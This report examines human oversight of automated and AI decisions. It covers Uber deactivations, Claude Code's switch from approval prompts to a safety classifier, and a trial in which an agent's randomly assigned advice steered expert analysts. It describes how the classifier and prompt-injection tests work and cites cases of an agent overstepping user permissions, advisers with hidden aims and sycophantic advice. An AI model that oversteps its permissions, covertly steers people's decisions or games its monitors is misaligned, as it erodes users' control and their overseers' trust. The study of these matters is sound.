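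Green's critique is also limited to human oversight, which he defines as judgement at the moment an algorithm gives a particular prediction or decision. A later appeal is different because the affected person can bring new facts. If software flags a driver for faking a location, a reviewer who asks the driver may learn that the phone was broken. The research showing that people are poor at correcting algorithms is much weaker evidence against such appeals, so it does little to weaken the case for rights to respond to and contest decisions.

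Green wants to replace routine human oversight with a requirement that agencies justify each algorithm in writing, provide evidence that any proposed human check works, and get public approval before using the algorithm. This would have exposed a symbolic review before it harmed anyone. It would also take time, and it suits governments better than companies, since no elected body approves Uber's fraud software. But a regulator could borrow the evidence requirement and refuse to treat review as meaningful until a company has measured how many wrongful decisions its reviewers correct.

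The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish raised a related concern about the reviewers. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argued that when a largely automated system fails, blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, who had limited control over the system. She compared the operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, because blaming the operator protects the reputation of the technology and its maker.

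In March 2018, for example, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, whose job was to take over if the software failed, had been looking at a phone. Investigators also criticised Uber's safety culture and its poor oversight of these drivers. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was partly at fault, but Uber had designed a job that required constant attention to a machine that rarely needed help.

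Data protection law handles this better than Elish's account might suggest, because its duties fall on the organisation. The Amsterdam court ruled against Uber, not against the two employees who had approved each deactivation. A company can still discipline its reviewers internally, or set a pace that makes mistakes likely and then blame the reviewers for them. California's AB 2575 addressed the same risk for health workers who rely on clinical software.

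The EU's Platform Work Directive addresses this problem more fully for app-based workers. Member states had to put it into national law by 2 December 2026. It requires a person to make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. People who oversee the software must have the competence, training and authority to override it, and companies may not punish them for doing so. Workers are also entitled to an explanation of decisions that software has "taken or supported", even when a person made the final decision. Under that rule, Uber would still have had to explain its software's role in the fourth driver's case after interviewing the driver.

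## Approval prompts in a coding agent: Claude Code from 2025 to 2026

In August 2025 Anthropic said that its coding agent, Claude Code, had to get a person's approval before changing any code or systems, a rule much like the Platform Work Directive's. A year later the company replaced that default with a classifier, a model that decides which actions to allow and which to block. The classifier now reviews most of the commands that people used to approve. Anthropic argued that people had largely stopped paying attention to the requests, and it published an experiment in which the classifier did far better than people did.

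Anthropic made the original promise in *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents*, whose first principle is that people should keep control of how an agent pursues their goals, especially when the stakes are high. For example, an agent that finds a company overspending on software subscriptions should probably ask before it cancels any. According to the framework, Claude Code applied this principle by letting the agent read files in its working folder freely but requiring it to ask before modifying anything. Users could stop it at any time and give it lasting permission for routine tasks.

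### What the prompt asked

When a developer asked Claude Code to fix a failing test, the agent read the relevant files and worked out a change. Under the old default, it then stopped and showed the developer the proposed edit or command. The developer could approve it, refuse it, or approve it and tell Claude Code not to ask about such commands again. A single task could produce dozens of prompts because the agent often proposed another step after reading the result of the last one. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) called this a safe default but noted that it kept developers from starting a large task and walking away.

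Many users had loosened the approval requirement before Anthropic changed the default. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Many of these rules were broad enough to cover almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skipped all permission prompts.

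Prompts can also be hard to judge for someone who does read them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the command would do to the user's files. A prompt might show only which script the agent will run, when the damage depends on what is inside the script. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, found that most prompts in working products show the raw command on a single line.

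### Approving a plan instead of each step

By April 2026, Anthropic had itself acknowledged in *Trustworthy agents in practice* that when a task takes dozens of actions, repeated prompts create friction and users sometimes tune them out. It offered Plan Mode as a remedy. In this mode, Claude Code explores the project without editing it and writes a plan, which the user can edit, approve or send back. The user can still interrupt after the work has started.

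Users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. But rejecting a plan doesn't necessarily mean the user caught a dangerous command. The button reads "No, keep planning", and a developer might press it because they would rather use a different database. People who ask for a plan have also chosen to review something, whereas a permission prompt interrupts other work.

A plan also leaves out the details that determine whether a step does damage. "Delete the outdated test data" may be a sensible step, but the user who approves it has not seen which folder the command will delete. Someone or something still has to check the commands. In the current version of Claude Code, the first option for approving a plan is "Yes, and use auto mode", which has the classifier check them. A second option lets the user review each edit.

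### A classifier becomes the default reviewer

Anthropic introduced auto mode on 24 March 2026 as an optional preview. It became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August, according to Hall (2026), in *PSA*. Anthropic's documentation describes how Claude Code now handles an action:

1. It applies any rules the user or organisation has set, which can allow an action, block it or require a prompt. It ignores "allow" rules so broad that they would let almost any code run.
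2. It lets the agent read files and edit most files in the project folder without further review.
3. It sends most other actions, including most shell commands, to the classifier.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way to continue.
5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this prevents the agent's explanations from leading the classifier to a bad decision. By default, the classifier blocks actions such as mass-deleting cloud storage, changing live systems and sending sensitive data outside the company. A user can lift many of these blocks by naming the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, but vague approval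 is not supposed to be enough.

In late October Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the same plans. It was also the default in Claude Science, an app that runs code for researchers, according to Anthropic (2026). In Claude Code it is now the default on every plan, including those for large companies, but organisations that use Anthropic's settings for US health privacy law still start in manual mode.

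Users can return to manual mode with a keyboard shortcut or make it their default. They can also keep auto mode and write rules that require a prompt for particular commands. Anthropic told users that anyone who had already chosen a default would keep it unless they accepted a one-time offer to switch. Administrators can set the starting mode for a whole organisation or turn auto mode off. Garner Health, a customer, made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees.

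Claude Code also lists recently blocked actions, which the user can then approve, and stores a transcript of each session. The classifier blocks the agent's attempts to write to those transcripts, which makes it harder for the agent to alter the evidence of what it did.

### What a 97% approval rate can show

Anthropic's first argument for the change was that users approve 97% of permission prompts. In March it had put the figure at 93%. The company acknowledged that most of the commands are probably safe, but took the high rate as a sign that many users were approving by reflex.

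They may have been, but the approval rate is weak evidence of it. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, ten of them dangerous. A careful user rejects those ten, rejects another 20 because they want the work done differently, and approves the remaining 97%. A second user rejects the same 20 but misses every dangerous request, and approves 98%. Their approval rates differ by only one percentage point, and the gap would be smaller if dangerous requests were rarer. A rejection rate for Uber's fraud reviewers would be hard to interpret for the same reason.

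Users' own accounts of how they review prompts are more mixed. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then ran a survey in which 107 people answered questions about permission requests. In the survey, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them, and 20.6% approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that reviewing everything defeated the purpose of a faster tool "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

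However, 76.6% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. If they do, a high approval rate for routine commands is harmless, because developers are saving their attention for the requests that matter. But people are poor judges of their own vigilance, as the doctors who trusted their AI-drafted messages showed. A better test is to give people a request known to be dangerous and see whether they approve it.

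### One dangerous command for each of 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran. Anthropic then checked whether auto mode would have blocked the same commands.

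The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, while the classifier blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reported that the classifier caught 800 commands that the testers missed, and that the testers caught six that the classifier missed. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
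| **Tester blocked it** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding human review of every command to the classifier would have raised the number caught in this experiment from 937 to 943, but it would have interrupted people at every command. People caught about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so the commands that got past the classifier seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

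The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue, but Anthropic did not report how many testers were in each group or whether the vendor randomized when the dangerous commands appeared. Testers who reached 50 prompts may also have worked differently from the start, for example by clicking faster.

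Fatigue can explain only part of the result, because testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. Some may not have understood the commands, and others may have ignored the prompts from the start. Reducing the number of prompts would do little for either group. Prompts that described what each command would do might help the first group, but Anthropic did not report testing any.

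### How far the experiment carries over

Chance cannot explain a gap this large, so the main doubt is whether paid testers behave like developers. The testers had no project of their own to lose, while a developer has a much stronger reason to stop a command that would delete a month of their own work. But developers would need to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did to match the classifier. Even if they caught three times as many, they would miss about 59%.

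Some testers may also have been much more careful than the average suggests. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the results would look the same whether every tester had a 14% chance of catching it or 14% of testers would catch every such command and the rest would catch none. If the second is closer to the truth, the new default could leave the careful group worse off. Anthropic acknowledged this in March, writing that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for anyone who approved every action carefully. These users can return to manual mode, and they are probably more likely than most to know about that option.

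The dangerous commands in the experiment were also meant to be obvious. For the March evaluation, Anthropic had collected 52 real cases in which Claude Code had gone beyond what an employee wanted. The classifier missed 17% of them, or about nine. Some of the 52 were included because an employee had refused the action, so attentive people can catch such mistakes. The sample was small, and Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier and moved it to a newer model.

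A reviewer must also let safe commands through, but the experiment tested only dangerous ones, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The March evaluation included 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees. A fast first stage flagged 8.5% of them, and a slower second stage, which re-examined only the flagged actions, reduced the false alarms to 0.4%. But the two stages together missed 17% of the 52 real dangers, while the first stage alone would have missed 6.6%. Anthropic accepted more missed dangers in return for fewer interruptions, a choice that individual users had previously made for themselves.

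People did much better in an independent experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Participants who decided on every action blocked an average of 59.6% of those seven.

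That is more than four times the rate among Anthropic's testers. Several differences could explain the gap. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, the participants knew that their job was to supervise the assistant, and 18 prompts are too few to tire most people. The low rate in Anthropic's experiment therefore doesn't show how well people review AI agents in general. But working developers face conditions closer to those in Anthropic's experiment, with long sessions, technical commands and a task to finish.

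In another group in Yan's experiment, a model approved eight routine actions and passed the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. These participants blocked 53.9%, so cutting the prompts from 18 to ten did not visibly make them more careful. Claude Code relies less on the person here, because its classifier usually blocks a dangerous action and tells the agent to try another approach.

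### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also examined real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that allowed it to use their data for training and analysis. An AI model scored each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A severity score of at least 7 out of 10 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a live database. Unrequested harm of that severity appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

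Unlike the paid testers' sessions, these sessions involved real work, but users were not randomly assigned to a mode. Auto mode was still optional, and its early users may have had more experience, better backups or less delicate projects. Any of these differences could have lowered the rate of serious harm even if the classifier had no effect.

The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. Suppose 100,000 sessions ran in each mode, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto mode sessions. Serious harm would then have occurred in 63 manual sessions and 72 auto mode sessions, so auto mode would have done slightly worse overall despite its lower percentage. If the systems had flagged fewer auto mode sessions than manual ones, auto mode's advantage would have been larger than the percentages suggest. Anthropic did not publish the numbers needed to compare the modes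 across all sessions.

A model used as the grader may miss some of the same harms that the classifier let through, which would make auto mode look safer than it is. Human graders could check for this by reviewing a sample of sessions without knowing which mode each one used.

Anthropic could have answered most of these objections by switching the default for a random half of its users in August and comparing the two groups a month later. Few companies are better placed to run such a trial, because Anthropic controls the default and already keeps the safety data.

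Anthropic also had commercial reasons to prefer the new default. Its *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. At business customers that adopted auto mode, the people using it submitted about 25% more code changes for review. Longer runs make the product more useful and bring in more revenue from customers who pay by usage. These incentives don't make the evidence wrong, but Anthropic chose which tests to run and which results to publish.

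Anthropic commissioned an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, which tried 720 times to hijack Claude models in auto mode with instructions hidden in material the agent read, and never succeeded. The same attacks succeeded 5.83% of the time against an OpenAI model in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running a similar automatic review. With the permission checks turned off, the attacks still succeeded only 0.09% of the time against Anthropic's latest models, so most of the resistance came from the models themselves, and the result provides little evidence about the classifier.

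Simon Willison, a developer who has long warned about such attacks, accepted the main argument that asking people to click "OK" every few steps would not make them safe. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) also pointed out that the classifier still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about hidden instructions. His reading seems fair, since there is a strong case that constant prompts work badly and a promising but incomplete one that auto mode causes less harm in real use.

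### Better means or a different promise?

One view is that Anthropic kept its 2025 commitment and found a better way to meet it. Asking for approval was meant to stop the agent from doing things its user did not want, and a check that catches 89% of dangerous commands does this better than one that catches 13.6%. The user still sets the task and can interrupt at any time. If the user writes "don't push", meaning "don't upload your changes", the classifier should block any attempt to do so until the user lifts the ban. Anthropic had also written in the framework that the right balance between autonomy and oversight would vary and that its approach would evolve.

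The other view is that the company changed what it meant by control. In 2025 Claude Code had to obtain human approval before any action that modified code or systems. By default it now edits most project files without prior review, and a classifier decides whether to allow most commands. The classifier estimates what the user would permit, but the user has not actually given permission. Anthropic examined the classifier's misses in March and found that in most of them the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. In one case, it treated a user's request to "clean up" a proposed change as consent to overwrite the project's history, which the user could have refused under the old default.

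Both views are partly right, because the framework contained a broad principle and a specific rule. Anthropic has dropped the rule as a default. The principle survives to the extent that people set limits for the agent and the classifier respects them, but there is reason to doubt that people will set limits. Yan asked a third group of participants to set standing rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting things. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the out-of-bounds actions that the assistant asked about. The share of those actions that this group blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than the share blocked by people who decided case by case.

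Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves during high-stakes changes to live systems. Under the new default, they have to remember to switch modes first, and most people don't change defaults. Under the 2025 framework, human control mattered most for high-stakes decisions, so a default that required approval prompts for a short list of high-stakes actions would fit the framework better.

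Purchases are an obvious candidate for that list. In July 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which could use websites on a person's behalf, and said the agent would ask permission before taking actions with real-world consequences, such as buying something. Anthropic is stricter in the browser. Its *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* bars Claude from making purchases in any mode and always requires explicit permission before Claude enters sensitive information into a website. OpenAI has also been cautious about automatic approval at times. Hall noted that it had once opted out of such a mode for its most powerful version of GPT-5.6.

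A person can judge a purchase more easily than a shell command if the prompt names the item, the seller and the price. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* criticised OpenAI's ChatGPT Actions, a feature that connects chatbots to outside services, for asking "Allow this action?" with no context.

Fewer prompts may also help people stay alert. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) modelled a reviewer who tires with each request and found that sending every risky action to that person can be less safe than sending fewer. The model was not tested with people, and Yan's results suggest that even rare, clear prompts have limits. Half of the 44 participants who saw only ten prompts approved a $12 travel insurance policy that was not part of the task. Some may have been careless, while others may have read the request and decided they wanted the insurance. An automated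 check that blocked the purchase would have protected the careless participants but overruled those who wanted the policy.

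## A trial of whether experts decide when an AI agent advises them

The dangerous commands that Anthropic showed its testers and the errors planted in the doctors' simulation were plainly wrong. But professionals also make many choices on which competent people could disagree, such as what to measure or which comparison to trust. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes a common assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make these choices themselves. Counting missed errors can't test that assumption, because neither option in such a choice is an error.

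*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether experts make their own decisions when an AI agent advises them, using a coin flip to choose which option the agent would favour. If they do, the coin flip should not affect their choices.

### A farming cooperative and five coin flips

Fifty professional analysts each spent about an hour working with Claude Code for a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative's board wanted to know whether to roll out or discontinue its advisory programme for members. The analysts had to estimate from made-up data how much the programme raised farm productivity, and the board wanted a gain of about 3% to 4%.

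All the participants had passed a test on causal inference, the methods for working out whether a programme caused a change. Most rated themselves proficient or expert, but almost a third had at most two years' experience in analysis (Cornelißen, 2026, *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken*).

The board had not defined productivity, and three other questions were also open. The last column of the table gives the share of analysts who chose the option their agent favoured (from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制*, 2026).

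| Decision | One option | The other option | Chose the agent's option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Farms that produce more count for more | 90% |
| Comparison | Changes over time in enrolled and other farms | Levels in the two groups, adjusted for other differences | 82% |
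| Farms covered | Enrolled farms only | All members | 81% |

Each choice could move the estimate by several percentage points. If the advice raised yield per hectare by 5% and costs per hectare by 4%, yield per unit of cost would rise by only about 1%. The programme would then pass the board's test on yield per hectare but fail it on yield per unit of cost.

For each of these decisions, and for the final recommendation, the researchers chose the agent's side by coin flip and assigned it through hidden instructions. The agent raised its option when the work reached that decision and made the best honest case for it. It was not allowed to invent data or hide unwelcome results, and it could change its position if the evidence clearly favored the other side. None of the analysts suspected that the researchers had assigned the agent's views.

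### From 86% agreement to a 72-point effect

Across the four analytical decisions, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. If they had ignored the agent, they would have matched it about 50% of the time, however popular either option was, because a coin flip determined which option each analyst's agent recommended.

If analysts choosing a measure of productivity agreed with their agents at the average rate of 86%, 43 of 50 analysts whose agent favoured yield per hectare would choose it. Among another 50 whose agent favoured yield per unit of cost, only the seven who disagreed would choose yield per hectare. The agent's recommendation would therefore change the share choosing yield per hectare from 14% to 86%, a difference of 72 percentage points.

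Assuming nobody deliberately did the opposite of what the agent suggested, 72 of the 100 would have followed it whichever way the coin fell. The other 28 would have made the same choice regardless, and the agent agreed with half of them by chance. The 95% confidence interval for the effect is 60 to 83 points, so even at the low end the coin flip determined three in five choices.

In 38 cases, the analyst stated a preference before the agent gave its own. These analysts switched sides 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them and 6% when it agreed. Herdağdelen and colleagues put the difference at 53 points (p < 0.001), though each percentage is based on only about 20 cases. One analyst spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a detailed plan, then conceded in a single line when the agent argued against parts of it.

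Changing people's minds with good arguments is a large part of what advice is for, but these analysts usually heard only one side. According to Cornelißen, the agent rarely explained why a competent expert might choose the other option, and on 39% of the decisions the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. If the coin had landed the other way, most of them would have heard an equally honest case for the opposite choice and accepted that instead.

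### A weaker effect on the recommendation

The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. When it favoured a rollout, 54% of analysts recommended one, compared with 36% when it favoured discontinuing the programme. The estimated effect was 17 percentage points (p = 0.069), which is not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. The researchers also tested whether the agent could get analysts to recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate. That effect was 23 points and even less certain (p = 0.110). With roughly 25 analysts in each randomly assigned group, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect.

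The agent may not have needed to push at this stage, because the earlier choices had largely determined whether the estimate cleared the board's threshold. The coin flips for the four analytical decisions correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. The 82% may be too high because the analysis was unplanned and the sample was small, but the explanation makes sense.

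It also suggests that a sign-off at the end of a task can come too late. MIT IDE, a research group on the digital economy, describes work by John Horton and Peyman Shahidi that found it most efficient to group an agent's tasks together and have a person contribute at the start and end. In the cooperative's case, that arrangement would leave all four analytical decisions to the agent.

### What the analysts said afterwards

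After the task, the analysts explained each choice in a questionnaire, without access to their conversation with the agent. They remembered most of their decisions accurately. In their explanations, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Those who had followed the agent on all four decisions were about as confident in the result as the rest (71 compared with 73 out of 100).

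The questionnaire asked participants why they had chosen an option, and people usually answer that with a reason, not with where they heard it. The 15% figure therefore doesn't show that the others were hiding anything, but it does mean that a sensible written justification is poor evidence of independent thought. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) draws a similar conclusion about asking people how much they relied on AI.

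People also misjudge how much things other than AI influence them. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers manipulated the listing prices of houses. Experienced estate agents were swayed as much as students, but the students admitted it and the estate agents largely denied it.

Conversation logs have a related problem, because a user who types "use yield per hectare" may be repeating what the agent argued a minute earlier. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to analyze about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and attributed about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, to users. That figure describes who made the decisions, but not whether the agent had argued for them first.

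### Fewer serious flaws, in less time

The agent also seems to have improved the work. Of the 61 analysts recruited, 11 chose to work without AI. Reviewers who did not know which analyses had involved the agent found serious flaws in six of the 11 done without it (55%) and three of the 50 done with it (6%). The median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 with it.

Because the 11 chose to work alone, they may have differed from the others in skill or approach. With so few of them, the true rate of serious flaws among such analysts could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to 79%. Other research is less favourable to agents. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026) reports on 20 professionals who did a data-science hiring test with an agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions.

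Still, a gap of 49 points is hard to dismiss. A board would be better off with a valid estimate based on the agent's preferred measure than with an invalid one that an analyst reached alone. The trial is therefore a much better argument for separating the judgement calls from the coding than for keeping agents out of such work, which it supports only weakly.

### How far the result carries

The trial measured how much the agent's advice influenced the analysts, but not whether that influence was harmful. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) gives the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which is that people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. Reliance can't be scored that way when both options are defensible, so nobody can say how many of the analysts should have resisted the advice.

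The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had begun. Registration is meant to stop researchers from choosing a method after seeing which one gives a striking result. Registering late could matter for a borderline finding, but it is very unlikely to explain an effect of 72 points.

The fictional stakes are a more serious limit. No farmer stood to lose anything, the analysts were new to agriculture, and someone with a real client could have phoned the board to ask what it meant by productivity. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, gave 3,132 people difficult questions along with wrong answers from an AI. Rewarding accuracy and penalising mistakes made participants follow the AI less, but they still declined to answer far less often than people who saw no AI answers. Those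 questions had right answers, so the two studies are only loosely comparable, but the result suggests that real stakes would shrink the effect without removing it.

More experience might not help much either. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that research experience, education and trust in AI did not reliably change how far analysts followed the agent. But fifty people are too few to rule out such differences, and the experts in Iqbal's study were more likely to slow down and scrutinise the agent's output.

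Unlike an ordinary agent, the one in the trial was also told to take a side. But ordinary agents have preferences too: when the researchers ran the agent without assigned views, it picked the same five options in 91% of runs. Outside the trial, no coin flip evens out those preferences. Analysts at ten firms could therefore reach the same conclusion because they all used the same model, and a client would be wrong to take their agreement as confirmation.

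### What a signature can still certify

A person who signs off on an analysis vouches that it contains no serious mistakes and, usually, that it reflects their own professional judgement. The trial casts doubt mainly on the second claim. A reviewer who looked only for errors would have correctly passed most of these analyses without noticing that a coin flip had determined which measure was used.

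This affects some safeguards that organisations already use. Reviewers asked to record why they agreed with the software, as Uber could have asked its fraud team to do, might only restate the software's reasons in their own words. A second signature adds little independence if both people consulted the same agent. Organisations therefore need to decide which choices require a person's own judgement, and Cornelißen reports that the researchers want teams to set aside time for those choices.

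### Asking for the person's view first

The simplest remedy is to have the analyst write down a choice and a reason before the agent recommends anything. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested a version of this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), in which 199 people made decisions about the nutritional content of meals with help from an AI. Some designs forced people to think before relying on the AI, including one that asked for their own decision first. Together, these designs led people to accept wrong suggestions less often than designs that only showed the AI's advice and an explanation, though people liked the more effective designs less.

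*First Impressions* (2026) found that AI summaries of product reviews influenced shoppers most when shoppers saw them first, and much less after they had read other customers' reviews. Forming one's own opinion first may not have the same effect as reading other people's.

Stating a view first is far from complete protection. In the cooperative trial, the agent's effect was 53 points among analysts who had already taken a side, compared with 72 overall, and the smaller effect may be because those analysts were more confident to begin with. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment in which 233 people rated their options before and after talking to an AI adviser. Advisers with a hidden aim of promoting a worse option shifted preferences by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions. Everyone gave a rating first, so the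 experiment can't show whether doing so reduced the advisers' influence.

Asking for the analyst's view first can also backfire if the agent sees it. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Schwardmann, 2026) studied 1,500 people making 30 kinds of decision, including moral and subjective ones. The AI offered more considerations in favour of users' initial leanings, although its advice still moved them away from those leanings on average. A product could avoid this sycophancy by hiding the analyst's view from the agent until the agent has given its advice.

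### Showing the best case for both options

An agent could instead present the strongest argument for each option and leave the choice open. This addresses the trial's most obvious problem, that analysts heard only one side. The closest good evidence comes from research on anchoring, the effect of a first number on later estimates. In *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (2000), Thomas Mussweiler, Fritz Strack and Tim Pfeiffer asked car experts to value a used car after hearing a high or low figure. The figure had less influence on experts who first had to think of reasons why it might be wrong.

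Those experts came up with the counterarguments themselves, which takes more effort than reading a list. Direct tests of agents that argue both sides of a judgement call are hard to find. An agent could also write a better case for the option it would recommend, or put that option first, so a company would need to check that swapping the order doesn't change what people choose. Turner suggests a version that users can try now by adding a standing instruction to the agent's configuration file, telling it to point out judgement calls and explain why a competent analyst might decide differently.

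### Recording where advice changed a decision

An audit trail could show the agent's influence if, for each important choice, it recorded what the person first preferred, what the agent advised and what the person finally chose. Without the first preference, the other two entries reveal very little. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that even with it, nobody can infer reliance when the person and the AI agreed from the start. The informative cases are therefore those in which they initially disagreed. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), an experiment with advice from several AI systems, similarly measured how often people changed their first answer to match the AI's.

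Researchers routinely use such records, but trials of them as a safeguard in ordinary work are hard to find. People in a hurry might enter a token first answer, or ask the agent in another window before entering one. Like approval rates, the share of disagreements in which people deferred to the agent would be hard to interpret on its own.

A company that wanted firmer evidence could repeat the trial on its own staff, using finished cases. It could tell them that the agent might argue for an assigned side, then flip a coin to pick the side for each choice. The warning would probably make people more careful than usual, so if the assigned side still had a large effect on their decisions, that would be a clear sign that they were not exercising independent judgement when they signed off.
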